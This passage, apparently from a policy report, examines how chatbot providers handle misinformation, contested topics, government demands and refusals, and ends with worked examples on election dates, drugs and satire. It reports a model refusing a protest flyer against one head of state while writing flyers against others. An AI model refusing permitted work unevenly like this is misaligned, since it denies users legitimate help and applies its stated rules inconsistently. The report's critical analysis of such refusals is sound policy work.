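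Although the two proposals reach different conclusions, both would make providers reveal more about how they shape answers, which would help critics and competitors find errors that ordinary users miss. The case for going further is strongest when someone has already reported a specific, checkable error. Zhang opposes a duty to respond even then, but a voter given the wrong election date cannot wait for the loss of customers to push the provider into correcting it.

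### What the companies' own rules say

Most providers have written rules on misinformation, but these cover what users may do with the product, not what the chatbot will say when someone asks it about a vaccine. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the main providers' terms in May and June 2025. Companies revise them often, so the wording may have changed since. The last column of the table adds what the companies had said about how their models handle contested subjects, drawn partly from the Oversight Board's 2026 report.

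| Provider | Rule on misinformation, mid-2025 | Stated approach to contested subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans it without defining it | Trains models to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals |
| Anthropic | Has the most detailed definition, which includes medical and scientific claims | Trains Claude to be "politically even-handed" |
| Google | Defines it broadly and mentions harm to health | Tries to reduce refusals of harmless requests |
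| Meta | Bans it without defining it | Reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4 |
| xAI | Has no such rule, but tells users not to mislead people about where outputs come from | Aims to "maximize" users' control |

Anthropic's definition covered deceptive information about a person or group, about laws and official procedures, and about health or science. It also covered conspiracy stories aimed at a particular target, and fake identities. A false voting date clearly falls under official procedures. The medical item is harder to apply because it banned "false or misleading" information without requiring intent to deceive. A student who asks for the best case for a minority view in medicine might break that rule, depending on how Anthropic reads "misleading".

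None of the five companies explained what harm each part of its restrictions was meant to prevent. International human rights law does not let a state ban information merely because it is false. Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, has said that a restriction needs a close and concrete connection to an aim such as protecting public health or other people's rights. A rule such as "do not use this product to deceive people about when, where or how to vote" would come much closer to that standard than a ban on "misinformation", because it specifies the conduct and the harm.

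Providers' written rules are a poor guide to what their models will write. Meta and OpenAI both banned misinformation without defining it, but Llama 4 wrote far more of the controversial posts in the think tank's 2025 test than GPT-5 did.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues suggest a useful distinction between a question and a request for advocacy. If a user asks whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in China, the chatbot can reasonably give the most reliable information or the range of views, and need not endorse a falsehood. If the user asks for a post arguing that it did, the words will be the user's own, and a provider that refuses should have a reason that satisfies the human rights test. The distinction works less well for deliberate deception. A fake election office notice is also the user's own message, but its purpose is to make readers believe something the user knows is false.

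### What a provider can do instead of refusing

Correcting a claim with sources is usually the best response when good evidence exists. If a user asks why voting machines switched votes in the last election, the chatbot can say that the premise is false and link to the audit or court decision that supports this correction. A refusal would withhold this information. The links must support the answer, though. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systems often misread or misused the sources they cited. A provider can test for this by checking a sample of answers against the linked pages, which is slower than counting links but much more informative.

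When the evidence is thin, the chatbot can **state its uncertainty**. Most chatbots already carry a general notice that they make mistakes, but it appears under every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers are doubtful. Providers still have a reason to keep the notice even if users ignore it, because it may help them in court, as ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters. It would be more useful for the chatbot to identify the doubtful part of an answer, for example by saying that a drug's effect on fever is well established but the evidence for its effect on hospital stays comes from two small trials. Providers would have to train chatbots to do this, since the people who rate answers tend to prefer confident ones. They would also have to keep the chatbot from hedging so much that users cannot tell a settled fact from a guess.

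**Presenting several views** suits disputes about values, such as whether a vaccine should be compulsory. The chatbot can set out the case for each side and let the user judge. On a factual question, the same method can mislead by making a refuted claim look like a respectable alternative. Many questions involve both facts and values. An answer about compulsory vaccination could state the known side effects as facts and then present the argument about personal freedom as a dispute, though some users will still find this evasive.

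When a provider cannot ignore a law, it can **limit the restriction to the country concerned** if the restriction is in the serving software and the software can determine where the user is. In a consumer app, an internet address gives a rough location. When a business builds its own product on a model, the provider may see only the address of the business's server, so it would have to rely on the business to pass on the user's country. Collecting more exact locations would solve that but reduce users' privacy, and in a repressive country a record of who asked about the king could be dangerous. Even a restriction limited to one country leaves people there without the answer.

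If the chatbot refuses, the provider can tell the user which rule caused the refusal. A message such as "A court order in your country prevents this answer" lets the user look elsewhere or complain about the order. The message should come from the software that applied the rule, not from the model. A refusal that comes from training is harder to label because the software applied no separate rule that it could record. In that case, an honest notice could say only that the model declined, that the serving software applied no legal restriction, and where to report a mistake.

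### The Oversight Board's recommendations and their costs

The Oversight Board wants providers to adopt several practices that grew out of its work on social media. The first is to publish and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output. Google, Meta and X already publish some information about requests to remove content. Reporting would cost a chatbot provider little compared with training a model. The bigger obstacle is political, because a government may retaliate if its request appears in a public report, and some orders are secret by law. Informal pressure is also hard to record. An employee would have to decide whether a minister's complaint over dinner was a request, and officials would soon meet less often with a company that reported every such remark.

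Providers should also publish a policy on government demands that conflict with international human rights law. Social media companies developed such policies partly through the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and other groups together to protect free expression and privacy. A published policy makes it harder for a company to give in quietly. But following it could mean losing a market, and if the government blocks the whole service, people there lose answers about medicine and schoolwork as well as politics.

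The Board's third recommendation is to tell users clearly when a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure has affected an answer. There is some evidence that large companies can do this, since Meta adopted similar advice from the Board in 2024 and published evidence that it had told users when a government request led to the removal of their posts. Such notices are harder to write for chatbots because an answer may reflect a dozen influences from training, while the removal of a post results from one decision. A notice listing all those influences would be useless. Providers could begin with the restrictions that their serving software applies, because they know the cause of those.

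The most laborious recommendation is to check whether a model has accidentally absorbed restrictive laws and customs, and to correct it if so. In its own test, the Board sent each model 1,400 requests about 10 jurisdictions, all in English. Covering 190 countries in 10 languages at the same rate would take 266,000 requests for each version of a model. A large provider could afford to run them, but checking the results would be harder. The Board had people label 1,090 responses to develop its automatic classifiers and another 390 to test them, and each new language would need its own reviewers. A small company might have to share tests with others or concentrate on the countries where its users live.

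Finally, the Board recommends that providers explain their approach to safety and risk in standard documents for the businesses and governments that build on their models. This takes little effort and would help a newspaper choose between two models. It would help much more if the documents included refusal rates by subject and country, because a general statement of support for free expression would not show that a model refuses most requests for flyers about a particular king.

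All of these measures cost providers money or lose them goodwill, and the benefits go mainly to users, so competition alone may not lead providers to adopt them. Even a provider that publishes every request it receives must still make the hardest decision, which is how its chatbot should handle a disputed claim.

### Three requests

If a user asks for a message telling people in one district that the election is on Wednesday, when it is on Tuesday, the chatbot should decline to write it and give the correct date. It could still give someone at an election office who is preparing a warning an example that labels the date as false.

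A chatbot should almost never refuse to tell a voter when the election is. A wrong answer can do serious harm, but the provider can make one very unlikely by having the chatbot look up the date on the election office's site and link to it. If the search fails, the chatbot should say so and refer the voter to the office. When someone reports a wrong date, the provider should confirm the error, correct it for all users within hours, and test whether differently worded questions bring it back. This is close to the duty the German court placed on Google, and a law could reasonably require it.

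If specialists disagree about whether to recommend a newly approved drug for mild illness, for example, a chatbot should separate what the trials have established from what the specialists dispute, say how strong the evidence is, and cite both the regulator and the serious critics. It should not settle the question by counting how many websites take each side. If a user asks for an opinion article against prescribing the drug, the chatbot should write it without inventing statistics. It is justified in refusing to write twenty fake patient testimonies, whichever side they support, because the user is asking for help with deception.

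The greater the risk to the user, the less doubt it should take to make the chatbot cautious. A small error in an account of the specialists' dispute can be harmless. But if the same user asks how many tablets to give a child, the chatbot should use an official dosing guide or refer the user to a pharmacist, and withhold any figure it cannot confirm.

A limerick that calls a president a peacock makes no factual claim, so a rule against misinformation should not apply to it. The provider may refuse a poem that urges people to attack the president, and may ask for a label on an invented quotation that readers could mistake for a real one. Otherwise the chatbot should write satire of a head of state. If the user seems to be in a country that jails people for such jokes, the chatbot can add a short warning about the law. A provider under a binding order in that country can withhold the poem there,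 name the law, and still write it for users elsewhere.

The provider should also treat every leader alike. When the Oversight Board asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a protest flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, the model wrote in one refusal that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The same model produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A provider can find such inconsistencies before release by changing only the name in a request and comparing the answers.
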